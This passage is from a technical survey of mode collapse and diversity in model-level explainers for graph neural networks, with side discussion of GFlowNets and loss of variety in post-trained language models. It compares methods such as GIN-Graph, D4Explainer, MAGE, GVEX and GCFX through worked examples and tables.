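Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, learn to build an object step by step so that the probability of generating each object is proportional to its reward. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) introduced them in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* and applied them to molecule design, among other tasks. If the reward is the class probability, a GFlowNet learns to generate each molecule in proportion to its class probability.

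| | Nitro group | Fused rings | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Share of outputs when maximising the average reward | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of outputs when sampling by reward | 49.5% | 48.5% | 2% |

The average reward falls only from 0.99 to 0.96, and the user now sees both patterns. To produce these shares, the network treats reward as a fluid that flows from the empty graph to the finished molecules. Suppose that starting with nitrogen leads only to the nitro molecule, and starting with carbon leads to the other two. The flow through nitrogen is then 0.99, and the flow through carbon is $0.97 + 0.04 = 1.01$. The network picks carbon $1.01/2.00 = 50.5\%$ of the time, and from there picks the rings $0.97/1.01 = 96\%$ of the time, which gives 48.5% overall. Training adjusts the flows until the amount entering each unfinished molecule equals the amount leaving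 it. Where several building orders lead to the same molecule, their flows add up to its reward, so having more building orders doesn't make a molecule more likely to be generated.

A GFlowNet's target distribution is the same as the optimum of the objective with an entropy bonus, with the logarithm of the reward as the score and $\tau = 1$. Sinha and colleagues aim at the same proportions with their correction to the reward. A GFlowNet therefore has the same trouble with junk as the entropy bonus. If 1,000 molecules, rather than just one, had a reward of 0.04, the two good ones would make up less than 5% of the outputs. Raising every reward to a power can fix this. With $10^{46}$ junk graphs at 0.04, a power of 40 leaves the junk with practically no probability and gives the nitro molecule 69% and the rings 31%. This works only if very little of the junk scores much above 0.04, which a user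 can't assume about a classifier that wasn't trained on junk.

Training may still fail to reach the target distribution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that FlowRL, which applies GFlowNet principles to language models, minimises the KL divergence from the generator to the target, and that this direction favours covering a few modes well. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* addresses the general version of this objection, arguing that the effect depends on how flexible the generator is. If the generator can represent only one bell curve and the target has two peaks, minimising this divergence settles on one peak, but a flexible generator can match both. The objection is therefore serious for a model with independent edges, like GNNInterpreter's, and weaker for one like XGNN's, where each edge depends on the graph so far.

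A GFlowNet needs no real data and suits the way XGNN already builds graphs. *DAG Matters!* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a GFlowNet to explain individual predictions of a GNN, but no published model-level explainer appears to use one.

### Language models that lose variety

The most active research on mode collapse now concerns language models. These models first learn to predict text from a very large collection, then go through post-training, which often uses a learned score of human preference as the reward. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the poems of one 70-billion-parameter model differed in meaning at each stage. The score fell from 45.4% for the original model to 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after training on preferences. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) still reports heavy repetition in a test that asks for unrelated words.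 Each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output on average, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three model families.

Image generators tuned on a reward have the same problem. They can score highly while producing a single style or overexposed pictures, according to Chen, Hu and colleagues in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. Explainers are in a similar situation because their score also comes from a network.

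*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* puts much of the blame on the objective. At a commonly used penalty weight of 0.001, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes one of two otherwise equal answers about $10^{43}$ times more likely. The proposed remedy, MARA, changes the reward of every answer above a pass mark. Let $a$ be the passing answer in the batch that the original model, $p_0$, finds most likely. Every passing answer $x$ then receives

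$$\bar{r}(x) = r(a) + \tau\big(\log p_0(a) - \log p_0(x)\big)$$

Substituting this into the formula for the optimum cancels $p_0(x)$, so all passing answers become equally likely. In one experiment, a model had to answer 1 or 2 and got the same reward for either. Ordinary training collapsed onto one answer in all but one run, while many MARA runs kept a nearly even split. Most of the collapsed runs chose 1, which the original model already preferred. Any that chose 2 must have drifted there during training, because the objective leaves the ratio between equally rewarded answers unchanged.

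The results on molecules are more modest. In one drug-design task, MARA raised the average number of distinct high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, but the number of broadly different structures went from 67 to 59, with a standard deviation of 8 across the MARA runs. A model that gives every passing molecule equal probability can still produce some patterns far more often than others. If 9,900 of 10,000 passing molecules contain nitro groups and the other 100 contain fused rings, only 1% of the model's samples will contain fused rings.

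MARA would also be risky in an explainer. It needs a reference $p_0$, which could be a generator trained on real molecules, and it gives the largest bonus to the passing outputs to which $p_0$ assigns the lowest probability. An unusual arithmetic answer that passes is still correct, but an unusual graph that passes may be nonsense that happens to get a high class score, and the bonus would cancel the prior's protection against it. Applying MARA only to outputs above a minimum level of realism would avoid this, but no published model-level explainer appears to do so.

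Zhang and colleagues look for the cause of mode collapse in the training data instead. People tend to prefer familiar text, so the learned reward contains a term $\alpha \log p_0(x)$, where $p_0(x)$ is the probability of the text $x$ under the original model. Using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters judged equally correct, they estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model they used for $p_0$. With a KL penalty of weight $\tau$, the optimal model gives equally good answers probabilities proportional to $p_0(x)^{1 + \alpha/\tau}$, so it favours common answers more than the original model did. An explainer that rewards each output for its likelihood under a model of real data, and also penalises distance from that model, would count realism twice in the same way.

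Their remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. Instead of asking for one joke, the user asks for five with their probabilities. In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. For jokes, however, most of the gain came from asking for a list. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for lists without probabilities and 3.01 for lists with them. The probabilities made more difference for poems, where the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

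*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent test of verbalized sampling, reported less favourable results. It compared the method with a simpler prompt that asks for all possible answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 87% of the valid answers with verbalized sampling and 93% with the simpler prompt, while a small Llama model covered 94% and 92% respectively. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that changing prompts or sampling settings wasn't enough to restore variety in book reviews and code.

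Verbalized sampling uses no real data at the time of the request, because it relies on what the model learned before post-training. XGNN and GNNInterpreter have no such earlier knowledge and take no instructions, so the prompt can't be used with them. No published model-level explainer appears to have tried an equivalent. A generator could still produce a set of five graphs, each conditioned on the ones before it. The lists of jokes suggest that this could help, but only if the training objective rewards variety within the set, since five copies of the best graph would otherwise get the highest total score.

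## Graph explainers that imitate real data

Several newer graph explainers train a generator on real graphs so that its outputs both resemble the data and score highly. GIN-Graph does this with a GAN, D4Explainer and DiGNNExplainer remove noise from random graphs, and MAGE assembles molecules from fragments. None of the four papers measures how much the explanations for one class differ from one another. *Graphon-Explainer* (Saha and Bandyopadhyay, 2024) does claim that its explainer generates diverse patterns.

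### High scores for chains and tangles

For the non-mutagenic class of MUTAG, *GIN-Graph* shows two degenerate outputs, a near-complete graph and a chain-like one. Both have a class probability of almost 100% and a cosine similarity above 0.9, the two quantities that GNNInterpreter was designed to raise. GNNInterpreter's limit on the number of edges can exclude the near-complete graph but not the chain-like one.

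*GIN-Graph* therefore also checks the number of edges per node, $x = e/n$. From the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $x$ among the real graphs of the class, it computes a degree score $d$ and a validation score $v$:

$$d = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad v = \sqrt[3]{s \cdot p \cdot d}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity and $p$ the class probability. For non-mutagenic molecules, $\mu$ is 1.12 and $\sigma$ is 0.044. A chain of 20 atoms has 19 bonds, so $x = 0.95$ and $d$ is about 0.0006. With a similarity of 0.9 and a probability of 1, $v$ is only about 0.08. A filter also rejects every graph whose $x$ is more than three standard deviations from the mean, here outside the range 0.988 to 1.252.

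The score does catch both kinds of degenerate output, but it can also penalise unusual molecules that are perfectly valid. A connected molecule with $n$ atoms and $r$ rings has $n + r - 1$ bonds, so the degree score depends only on its size and number of rings. For 20 atoms, again with $s = 0.9$ and $p = 1$:

| Rings | Edges per node | Degree score | $v$ | Passes the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
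| 0 | 0.95 | 0.0006 | 0.08 | No |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.28 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.28 | 0.63 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.93 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 0.89 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.19 | 0.56 | Yes |

The filter rejects every molecule without rings unless it has at least 84 atoms. A molecule with one ring passes but ranks far below one with three, even if the classifier is equally certain of both. The similarity $s$ also measures closeness to a class average, so a rare kind of molecule can score low on two of the three factors. But a cluster of four atoms all bonded to one another, with a tail of 16 more, has 22 bonds and gets the same degree score as a molecule with three ordinary rings.

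### An adversarial generator with a class loss

GIN-Graph generates its graphs as follows:

1. A generator network turns a random code into two tables, one for the edges and one for the node types.
2. The program samples a graph from the tables, using a smooth approximation that lets the gradient through.
3. A discriminator, itself a GNN, learns to tell these graphs from real ones, using the Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty.
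4. The classifier scores the same graphs. The generator then minimises $L_G + \lambda L_c$, where $L_G$ is lower for graphs that the discriminator rates as more realistic, and $L_c = -\log p_c$ is the class loss.
5. A filter based on the edges per node or on $v$ removes poor graphs.

All the edges depend on one shared code, so this generator can represent a choice between two motifs, which GNNInterpreter's independent edges cannot. Whether it keeps both depends on $\lambda$. Suppose the real graphs contain motifs A and B, the classifier gives A the higher probability, and the two motifs are a distance $w$ apart. If a generator that matches the data replaces B with A, and B made up a share $q$ of the graphs, the Wasserstein distance rises by $qw$ and the class loss falls by $q\log(p_A/p_B)$. The share cancels, so dropping B lowers the total whenever

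$$\lambda \log\frac{p_A}{p_B} > w$$

With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97 and $w = 1$, this happens once $\lambda$ exceeds 49. If the classifier gives B a probability of only 0.60, a $\lambda$ of 2 is enough. The calculation assumes a perfect discriminator, but it shows that a heavy class loss can make the generator collapse again and lose even a majority pattern. The researchers adjusted $\lambda$ and three other settings for each dataset.

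GIN-Graph was compared with GNNInterpreter on classifiers for MUTAG and three synthetic datasets, Motif, Shape and Cyclicity. GNNInterpreter ran with 1,000 different sets of hyperparameters, while GIN-Graph ran ten times and produced 100 graphs each time. The table gives the average validation scores of the best 10 and best 100 graphs for some of the classes.

| Class | GIN-Graph, best 10 | GIN-Graph, best 100 | GNNInterpreter, best 10 | GNNInterpreter, best 100 |
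|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic | 0.984 | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.417 |
| Non-mutagenic | 0.971 | 0.751 | 0.957 | 0.675 |
| Wheel | 0.949 | 0.765 | 0.960 | 0.486 |
| House-X | 0.934 | 0.675 | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| Acyclic | 0.004 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |

GIN-Graph clearly produces more graphs that look typical of their class. But the score rates each graph separately, so 100 copies of the best graph would score higher than 100 different good ones. The score can also fit a class badly. GIN-Graph's acyclic graphs score almost zero, although the paper describes them as acceptable, possibly because a tree with $n$ nodes has $1 - 1/n$ edges per node. If the real trees are all large, their values cluster just below 1, and a small, correct tree looks abnormal.

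Neither explainer covered both NO2 and NH2 in its explanations of mutagenicity, although *GIN-Graph* takes both to be strong evidence for it. This omission may be correct, since the influence of NH2 on the labels is disputed. The researchers also repeatedly removed atoms from real molecules while checking the classifier's output, and the trimmed molecules tended to keep NO2. They conclude that the classifier had only partially learned the important patterns.

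They used the same trimming to prepare the training graphs for Motif and Cyclicity, because a motif of four or five nodes is hard to find in a graph of more than 50. (The paper counts a removal as successful if the class probability falls. This is probably a mistake, since it would favour cutting out the motif.) However, trimming can also remove patterns that matter. On MUTAG it sometimes broke the carbon rings, so a generator trained on those molecules would have had fewer rings to imitate.

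### Keeping the best of twenty candidates

D4Explainer uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to undo random noise. During training, the program takes a real graph and flips each possible edge, from present to absent or the reverse, with a probability between 0 and 0.5. At 0.5, nothing of the original structure remains. The network learns to predict the original edges from the noisy graph. For model-level explanations, the classifier plays no part in this training and only guides the generation that follows:

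1. Start with a random graph of $N$ nodes, in which each edge is present with probability 0.5.
2. Use the network to draw $K$ candidate graphs without noise.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest class probability.
4. Add noise to it again, but slightly less than before.
5. Repeat the last three steps $T$ times.

The researchers recommend at least 20 candidates and 50 steps.

Step 3 can remove variety that the network has learned. *D4Explainer* first derives a rule that weights each possible graph by its class probability. Applying the rule exactly would mean scoring every possible graph, so the algorithm keeps the best candidate instead. Suppose that 90% of the candidates contain motif B, with a class probability of 0.97, and 10% contain motif A, with 0.99. The weighted rule would still select B about 90% of the time, but keeping the best of 20 candidates selects B only if none of them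 contains A, which happens 12% of the time. The same would happen if A's lead were only 0.0001. Picking one of the 20 at random, in proportion to class probability, would stay much closer to the weighted rule.

More selection raised D4Explainer's score. With 20 candidates and six-node graphs for the Mutagenicity dataset, the average class probability over 100 explanations was 0.524 after 10 steps, 0.812 after 50 and 0.832 after 100. XGNN reached 0.523 at that size. D4Explainer's graphs were also sparser, with a density (edges divided by the square of the number of nodes) of 0.278, against 0.537 for XGNN. A six-node graph can reach 0.537 only if each edge is counted twice, so the averages correspond to about 5 and 10 edges. D4Explainer therefore avoids near-complete graphs, but a typical output of that size probably has no ring, because connecting six nodes takes at least five edges.

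*D4Explainer* lists diversity among its strengths, but its evidence for this comes only from counterfactual explanations, which are small changes to one graph that alter its predicted class. In its figures, some counterfactuals destroy the original motif and others turn it into the motif of another class. The paper also compares only counterfactuals with the distribution of real graphs. For model-level explanations, it reports class probability and density and shows a few examples.

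### One graph out of 1,536

DiGNNExplainer separates generation from the classifier completely. Das and Heindorf (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*, designed it for networks with several types of node. One example is DBLP, which links authors, papers, conferences and terms. The classifier predicts each author's field of research. The method has five steps:

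1. Cut small graphs out of the network. Starting from a random author, a simulated forest fire spreads from neighbour to neighbour until it has burned exactly $n$ nodes. This gives 200 graphs for each of six sizes. For MUTAG, the method uses whole molecules instead.
2. Train a separate diffusion model on each size, and generate 256 graphs with each, or 1,536 in total.
3. Generate node features, such as an author's keywords, with further diffusion models.
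4. Discard graphs that link types of node never linked in the data.
5. Run the classifier on the rest, and keep the graph with the highest probability for each class.

For DBLP, 231 of the 1,536 candidates survived the checks. For MUTAG, 731 were connected. If 1% of these molecules contained a rare pattern, there would be about seven examples of it, but the last step returns only one molecule per class. Das and Heindorf note that the program can also return the top $k$ graphs by probability, though these could all contain the same motif. The raw candidates are therefore a better place to look for variety than the final explanations.

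The generator can also miss patterns before selection starts. For MUTAG, it learned from only 38 molecules. A random sample of that size has a 14% chance of missing a kind of molecule that makes up 5% of the data, and a 46% chance of missing one that makes up 2%. The explanations are also limited to 15 nodes. Every MUTAG compound contains a nitro group, so one with three fused six-membered rings has at least 16 atoms, not counting hydrogens. A generator trained only on molecules of up to 15 atoms can't learn that combination from complete examples.

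Das and Heindorf measure realism by the maximum mean discrepancy between generated and real graphs, where lower is better. They compare the number of neighbours per node, the clustering coefficient (which depends on the number of triangles) and the spectrum, a set of eigenvalues that reflects a graph's overall structure. They also report the class probability of the chosen graphs and the share of the data's own motifs that these graphs contain. The results for MUTAG were:

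| Explainer | Neighbours | Clustering | Spectrum | Class probability | Motifs contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGNN | 0.216 | 0.853 | 0.080 | 0.952 | 0.367 |
| GNNInterpreter | 0.240 | 1.002 | 0.071 | 0.780 | 0.324 |
| D4Explainer | 0.603 | 0.033 | 0.587 | 0.433 | 0.294 |
| DiGNNExplainer | 0.213 | 0.000 | 1.042 | 1.000 | 0.425 |

Das and Heindorf conclude that DiGNNExplainer produces the most realistic graphs, but this holds only for some of the measures. On all seven datasets, its graphs matched the spectrum of the real graphs less closely than those of all three rivals. The perfect clustering result is also easy to obtain, because any graph without triangles, including a plain chain, has a clustering coefficient of zero. The class probabilities were lower on synthetic data, and on a dataset with three motifs DiGNNExplainer averaged 0.432 and D4Explainer 0.666. Das and Heindorf attribute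 their low figures on synthetic data to a classifier that strongly favours one class.

### Molecules assembled from fragments

MAGE builds a molecule from whole fragments, such as rings, instead of single atoms:

1. Cut every molecule in the dataset at the bonds that link separate parts. The resulting fragments are the candidate motifs.
2. For each molecule, learn weights for its motifs that add up to 1, so that the weighted sum of the motifs' embeddings leads the classifier to the same prediction as the molecule itself.
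3. Multiply each weight by the molecule's class probability, and average the products over all the molecules that contain the motif.
4. Keep the motifs whose average exceeds a threshold.
5. Train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs into random codes and rebuilds them, on the molecules the classifier assigns to the class. It represents each molecule as a tree of motifs.
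6. To generate a molecule, turn a random code into a tree and join its motifs. Discard chemically impossible joins, and choose the one that the classifier scores highest.

The averaging in step 3 lets a motif found in ten molecules score as highly as one found in a thousand, whereas comparison with a class average favours common motifs. But the threshold can exclude motifs from molecules that contain many of them. If a molecule has more than ten equally weighted motifs, each gets a weight below 0.10, the threshold that gave the best class probability for mutagenic molecules. Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.10 reduced the number of motifs from 1,591 to 1,206. *MAGE* treats the excluded motifs as noise, but some could have been weak or unusual evidence for the class.

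The researchers tested MAGE on six sets of molecules, including Mutagenicity, three sets of compounds tested for causing cancer in rats or mice, and 40,353 compounds tested against lung cancer cells. All of MAGE's molecules were chemically valid, largely because its last step discards impossible joins. On Mutagenicity, 29.5% of XGNN's molecules and 16% of GNNInterpreter's were valid. MAGE's average class probabilities were 0.998 and 0.994 for the two classes, compared with 0.899 and 0.983 for XGNN.

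The 100% novelty score in *MAGE* is evidence against memorisation but not against collapse. The paper shows randomly selected molecules, which is fairer than picking the best, but it doesn't count how many distinct molecules or motifs appear among the 1,000 it scored for each class. Counting them would have taken little extra work, since MAGE needs only about three seconds to generate 1,000 molecules after nine minutes of training on Mutagenicity.

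### Does a realistic graph explain the classifier or the data?

A generator trained on nitro compounds will produce nitro groups even if the classifier ignores them. Its outputs may therefore reveal more about the data than about the classifier. *GIN-Graph* replies that an explanation of a model must use feedback from that model, while an explanation of a dataset looks for patterns in the data alone. It adds that the two explanations may look alike if the model has learned the data perfectly.

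It is unclear how much feedback from the classifier is enough. In D4Explainer and DiGNNExplainer, the classifier only chooses between candidates that another network has produced. When *MAGE* trained its generator only to rebuild molecules, the average class probabilities were still 0.983 and 0.989. The classifier still influenced these results, because it had selected the motifs and the training molecules and it ranked the possible joins. But rewarding the class score during training added less than 0.02 to the probabilities.

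Unrealistic graphs can also mislead. In an example from *D4Explainer*, another explainer changed a node's predicted class from "tree" to "cycle" by deleting nearby edges, although the result contained no cycle. The paper attributes this to the classifier being unreliable on graphs unlike its training data. Das and Heindorf similarly argue that high scores can come from graphs that would never occur in practice, so they also count the data's motifs in each explanation. For real datasets, though, they find those motifs with an algorithm that doesn't use the classifier. An explanation can therefore do well on this measure by containing common fragments that don't affect the prediction.

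Realistic explanations suit a user who wants to know how a classifier handles ordinary inputs, but they are riskier for someone looking for its mistakes. For the House-X class, *GIN-Graph* counts its explainer's correct drawing of the motif as a success and GNNInterpreter's incorrect one as a failure. It also reports that removing the motifs from real graphs reduced the classifier's accuracy from over 99% to almost zero, and concludes that nothing else is critical to the prediction. But Wang and Shen's classifier accepted eight incorrect versions of House-X more than half the time, which they discovered because GNNInterpreter had drawn a wrong one. Removing the motif can't reveal this fault. A generator trained on graphs that contain only the correct House-X is unlikely to draw the incorrect versions, so if the classifier in *GIN-Graph* had the same fault, its realistic explanations would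 hide it.

An experimenter could test the objection by training two classifiers on the same molecules, one with the true labels and one with the labels reversed for all fused-ring molecules. If an explainer returned much the same molecules for both, it would be describing the data rather than the classifiers. None of the four papers appears to include this control, although the earlier experiment with swapped colour channels was a similar test for images.

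## Explaining a class by a set of patterns

An explainer can also avoid mode collapse by looking for a few patterns that together account for the class, rather than for the input with the highest score. A second version of the same nitro group then adds almost nothing to the explanation, even if it scores highly. Clustering a class's photographs into facets was an early step in this direction.

### Choosing patterns by what they add

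Let $D$ be the real graphs that the classifier assigns to a class, and let $D_p$ be the graphs in $D$ that pattern $p$ covers, for example because they contain it. If a user has room for $K$ patterns, the coverage objective is

$$\max_{|S| \le K} C(S), \qquad C(S) = \Big|\bigcup_{p \in S} D_p\Big|$$

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known fast algorithm always finds it. Greedy selection is a simple substitute. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the pattern that covers the most uncovered graphs.

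Suppose a class has ten graphs and there are three candidate patterns, where A′ is A with a small change.

| Pattern | Graphs covered | Gain as the first pick | Gain after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 6 | 6 | – |
| A′ | 1 to 5, and 7 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 8 to 10 | 3 | 3 |

The two patterns with the widest individual coverage, A and A′, reach seven graphs between them. Greedy selection takes A and then B, and reaches nine. (A and A′ tie for the first pick, but starting with A′ also leads to nine.)

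Greedy selection always reaches at least about 63% of the best possible coverage. To see why, let the best $K$ patterns cover $C^*$ graphs, and suppose greedy selection has covered $C$ so far. Those $K$ patterns include at least $C^* - C$ graphs that it has missed, so one of them would add at least $(C^* - C)/K$. The next greedy pick adds at least as many. Each pick therefore closes at least $1/K$ of the remaining gap, and after $K$ picks

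$$C \ge \Big(1 - \big(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\big)^K\Big) C^* \ge \Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\Big) C^* \approx 0.63\, C^*$$

Greedy selection can fall short of the best set. Suppose there are twelve graphs, and pattern P covers 1 to 6, Q covers 7 to 12, and R covers 1 to 4 and 7 to 10. If two patterns are allowed, greedy selection picks R first and ends up covering ten graphs, while P and Q together cover all twelve. R could be a vague fragment that two real motifs share, so the most prominent pattern in a greedy set may fail to distinguish two kinds of evidence.

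The guarantee requires that every pattern counts equally towards the limit $K$, that adding a pattern never lowers the coverage, and that the coverage a pattern adds never increases as the set grows, which is called submodularity. Submodularity would fail if a graph counted as covered only when it contained two of the chosen patterns, because the first pick would add nothing and the second might add a lot. The guarantee also compares the result only with other sets from the same candidates, so the result can still miss a useful pattern that was never proposed.

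As with recall, a pattern should count only if it also affects the classifier, or a single carbon atom would win.

### Patterns cut from real graphs

*View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes GVEX. For each graph, GVEX first extracts a subgraph that accounts for the label. In the paper's example, the classifier no longer labels a molecule mutagenic once this subgraph is removed. GVEX then summarises the subgraphs with a smaller set of patterns, which together must include every node of every subgraph. A user can search the data for these patterns, for instance to find which non-mutagenic molecules contain one of them.

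The example has only four molecules, but it shows why more than one pattern per class is useful. GVEX returns two patterns for the mutagenic class, and chemists recognise both as toxic. It also returns two for the non-mutagenic class, but these are also toxic groups. An analyst could check whether the classifier mistakenly treats these groups as evidence of safety.

GVEX treats coverage as a constraint. The user sets a minimum and a maximum number of nodes to cover in each class, and within those limits GVEX looks for nodes with a strong and varied influence on the classifier's features. This problem is NP-hard even for graphs without edges. The main algorithm guarantees at least half of the best possible value. A streaming version, which reads the nodes in batches and updates its patterns as it goes, guarantees a quarter of the best value for the data it has read so far.

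A user can therefore stop the streaming version at any time and still be guaranteed a quarter of the optimum, but this is weak protection against collapse. If four kinds of evidence contributed equally to the value, an explainer that found only one of them would meet the guarantee. These are worst-case limits, and actual results may be much better.

### Counterfactual graphs with wide coverage

For a mutagenic molecule, a counterfactual might be the same molecule without its nitro group, if that changes the predicted class. Hu and Liu (2026), in *GCFX*, generate many counterfactuals and keep a small set of them as the explanation of a class:

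1. Two encoder networks read a real graph. One learns to help reconstruct it under its own label, and the other to produce a similar graph under the opposite label.
2. The program replaces the vector for each node with the nearest of 1,024 learned vectors. Hu and Liu include this step partly because ordinary graph autoencoders can produce samples that lack diversity.
3. A decoder turns the vectors into several candidate graphs for each real graph.
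4. The program ranks the candidates and starts the set with the top one. It then adds candidates greedily until the set has 50 graphs for a real dataset or 20 for a synthetic one.

A counterfactual covers every real graph within a fixed edit distance of it. The ranking in step 4 mixes coverage with other qualities, so the first pick may not have the widest coverage. Even if that pick added nothing, the other 49 would still be guaranteed to reach at least 62.8% of the optimum, compared with 63.6% for 50 greedy picks. Both figures apply to coverage as the program measures it, using edit distances that a neural network only estimates.

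Hu and Liu compare GCFX with two alternatives. GCFExplainer finds candidates with a random walk through edited versions of the real graphs. CLEAR+ combines CLEAR, which generates counterfactuals for individual graphs, with GCFExplainer's greedy selection. The cost in the table summarises the distance from each real graph to its nearest counterfactual, so lower is better. BBBP is a set of molecules labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain.

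| Dataset | Coverage, GCFX | Coverage, GCFExplainer | Coverage, CLEAR+ | Cost, GCFX | Cost, GCFExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5Motif (synthetic) | 41.3% | 33.2% | 20.4% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Mutagenicity | 59.8% | 53.3% | 23.7% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| AIDS | 31.9% | 27.3% | 11.4% | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| BBBP | 29.9% | 28.8% | 13.8% | 0.18 | 0.16 |

GCFX has the highest coverage on every dataset, though its lead on BBBP is only about one percentage point. Its cost is also higher than GCFExplainer's on all three real datasets. Both can be higher because coverage counts only graphs within the distance limit, while cost also includes those outside it.

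The comparison between GCFExplainer and CLEAR+ is the most informative for mode collapse because both use the same selection rule. On Mutagenicity, one covers 53% of the class and the other 24%. The selection rule can't make up for a generator that produces the wrong candidates, because it can only choose from the candidates it is given.

The best sets still leave much of each class uncovered, but they don't necessarily miss patterns. One class of P5Motif contains six planted motifs, each attached to a random graph of 5 to 20 nodes. The edit distance includes the random part, so a counterfactual that removes the right motif can still be far from most graphs with that motif. Counting how many of the six motifs the 20 counterfactuals remove would have tested this directly, but Hu and Liu report only coverage.

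### Small shapes and a one-layer student

In *GNNAnatomy*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) criticise three assumptions behind earlier model-level explainers: that the input with the highest confidence represents the class, that one explanation is enough for a whole class, and that users can trust an explanation without further evidence. They object to maximising confidence because a classifier may have learned some graphs only partially. It labels these graphs with less confidence, so a search for the highest probability tends to miss what they have in common.

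GNNAnatomy doesn't generate graphs, but describes each real graph by how often 29 small shapes, called graphlets, occur in it. These are all the connected shapes with three, four or five nodes (2, 6 and 21 of them, respectively). A single-layer "student" model then learns to predict the classifier's probabilities from these frequencies. For each class, GNNAnatomy reports the shape that contributes most to the student's output on average, along with any others whose contributions have a correlation above 0.5 with that shape's contributions.

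These extra shapes don't provide the missing variety, because they tend to occur in the same graphs as the main one. A pattern that replaces the main one in other graphs would usually have a negative correlation with it. The variety has to come from the user, who looks at a map of all the graphs and draws a loop around some of them. One axis of the map summarises the classifier's embeddings, and the other summarises the shape frequencies. For the chosen subset, GNNAnatomy finds the shape $g$ that best separates the two classes. Its formula simplifies to

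$$\max_g \; (w_{0,g} - w_{1,g})(\bar{f}_{0,g} - \bar{f}_{1,g})$$

where $w_{0,g}$ and $w_{1,g}$ are the student's weights for the two classes, and $\bar{f}_{0,g}$ and $\bar{f}_{1,g}$ are the shape's average frequencies in each class within the subset. The weights are the same for every subset. Two subsets can get different explanations only because their frequencies differ, so the method would miss a shape that the classifier treats as evidence for one class in some graphs and for the other class elsewhere.

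On a set of Reddit threads, the map led to a second kind of evidence within the discussion class. Many discussion threads have a heavily branching shape, which separates them from question-and-answer threads. Another group of discussion threads has few branches. The shape that best separates this group is typical of question-and-answer threads, with a few users each connected to many others. The classifier may therefore recognise these discussions mainly by the absence of that shape.

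Lu and colleagues also compare their explanations with the best published examples from XGNN and GNNInterpreter. They point out that GNNInterpreter's graphs for wheels and grids in the synthetic dataset Shape don't look like wheels or grids. Their own explanation for wheels is a triangle with a short chain attached, which they attribute to noise in the data. For the houses and rings, GNNAnatomy reports that a triangle is enough to identify a house, and its tests suggest that the classifier uses the shortcut the dataset makes possible, treating everything without a triangle as a ring.

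The comparison on MUTAG is less convincing. Lu and colleagues claim that only their method identifies both NO2 and NH2. However, they trained their classifier without atom types, so neither it nor the 29 shapes can distinguish a nitrogen with two oxygens from any other atom with two neighbours. In versions of MUTAG without hydrogen atoms, NH2 is just one node. XGNN and GNNInterpreter explained different classifiers that did receive atom types, and the comparison is by eye, so it doesn't establish which method misses fewer patterns.

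### Patterns from hidden units

A classifier's hidden units offer another way to get several patterns for one class. *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* describes a search for a short logical description of the nodes on which each unit is active. The search combines simple statements, such as "is a nitrogen" or "is next to an oxygen", using "and", "or" and "not". To score a description, it divides the number of nodes that are both described and active by the number that are either, then multiplies the result by the share of the unit's activation that falls on the described nodes. If three nodes are both, six are either, and 80% of the activation falls on the described nodes, the score is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$.

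For networks whose last part is a single layer, the explanation of a class consists of every unit with a positive weight for that class. It can therefore include a weaker NO2 detector alongside a strong ring detector. The method also finds patterns for the non-mutagenic class, which is harder to describe. One unit responds to parts of a molecule that belong to neither a carbon ring nor an NO2 group.

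There can be fewer patterns than units. At least three units in the MUTAG network behave in much the same way, so a list ordered by weight could show one pattern three times. Greedy selection over the nodes that the units detect would remove these duplicates. A unit with a positive weight also may not help to separate the classes. In the film network, some units that detect actors with many connections have positive weights for both "action" and "romance".

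### Missing candidates and the size of the set

All these methods choose from a limited pool of patterns. GVEX takes its patterns from real graphs, so it can't show patterns that the classifier would accept but that never occur in the data, such as an iodine chain or an incorrect House-X. GCFX can generate new graphs, but it trains its generator to stay close to real ones.

GNNAnatomy stops at five nodes because including six-node shapes would give people 112 more to tell apart. For MUTAG, Lu and colleagues added the six-node ring by hand, which they could do only because they already knew it was important. A pattern of three fused rings is far beyond the five-node limit. The search over hidden units similarly depends on the statements researchers choose for each dataset.

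The user also has to decide how many patterns to include. In the example with ten graphs, A and B cover nine, and A′ adds only graph 7. Reporting the gain from each pick would show when further patterns stop adding much. However, a rare but separate pattern C that covers only graph 7 would have the same gain as A′, so someone still has to compare the patterns themselves to tell a near-copy from a new kind of evidence.

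### High fidelity and impossible molecules

A set can also score well while the patterns the user sees are wrong. GraphTrail (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024) explains a GNN with logical rules about computation trees. A computation tree records which neighbours pass information to a node. GraphTrail then draws a subgraph for each tree so that people can read the rules.

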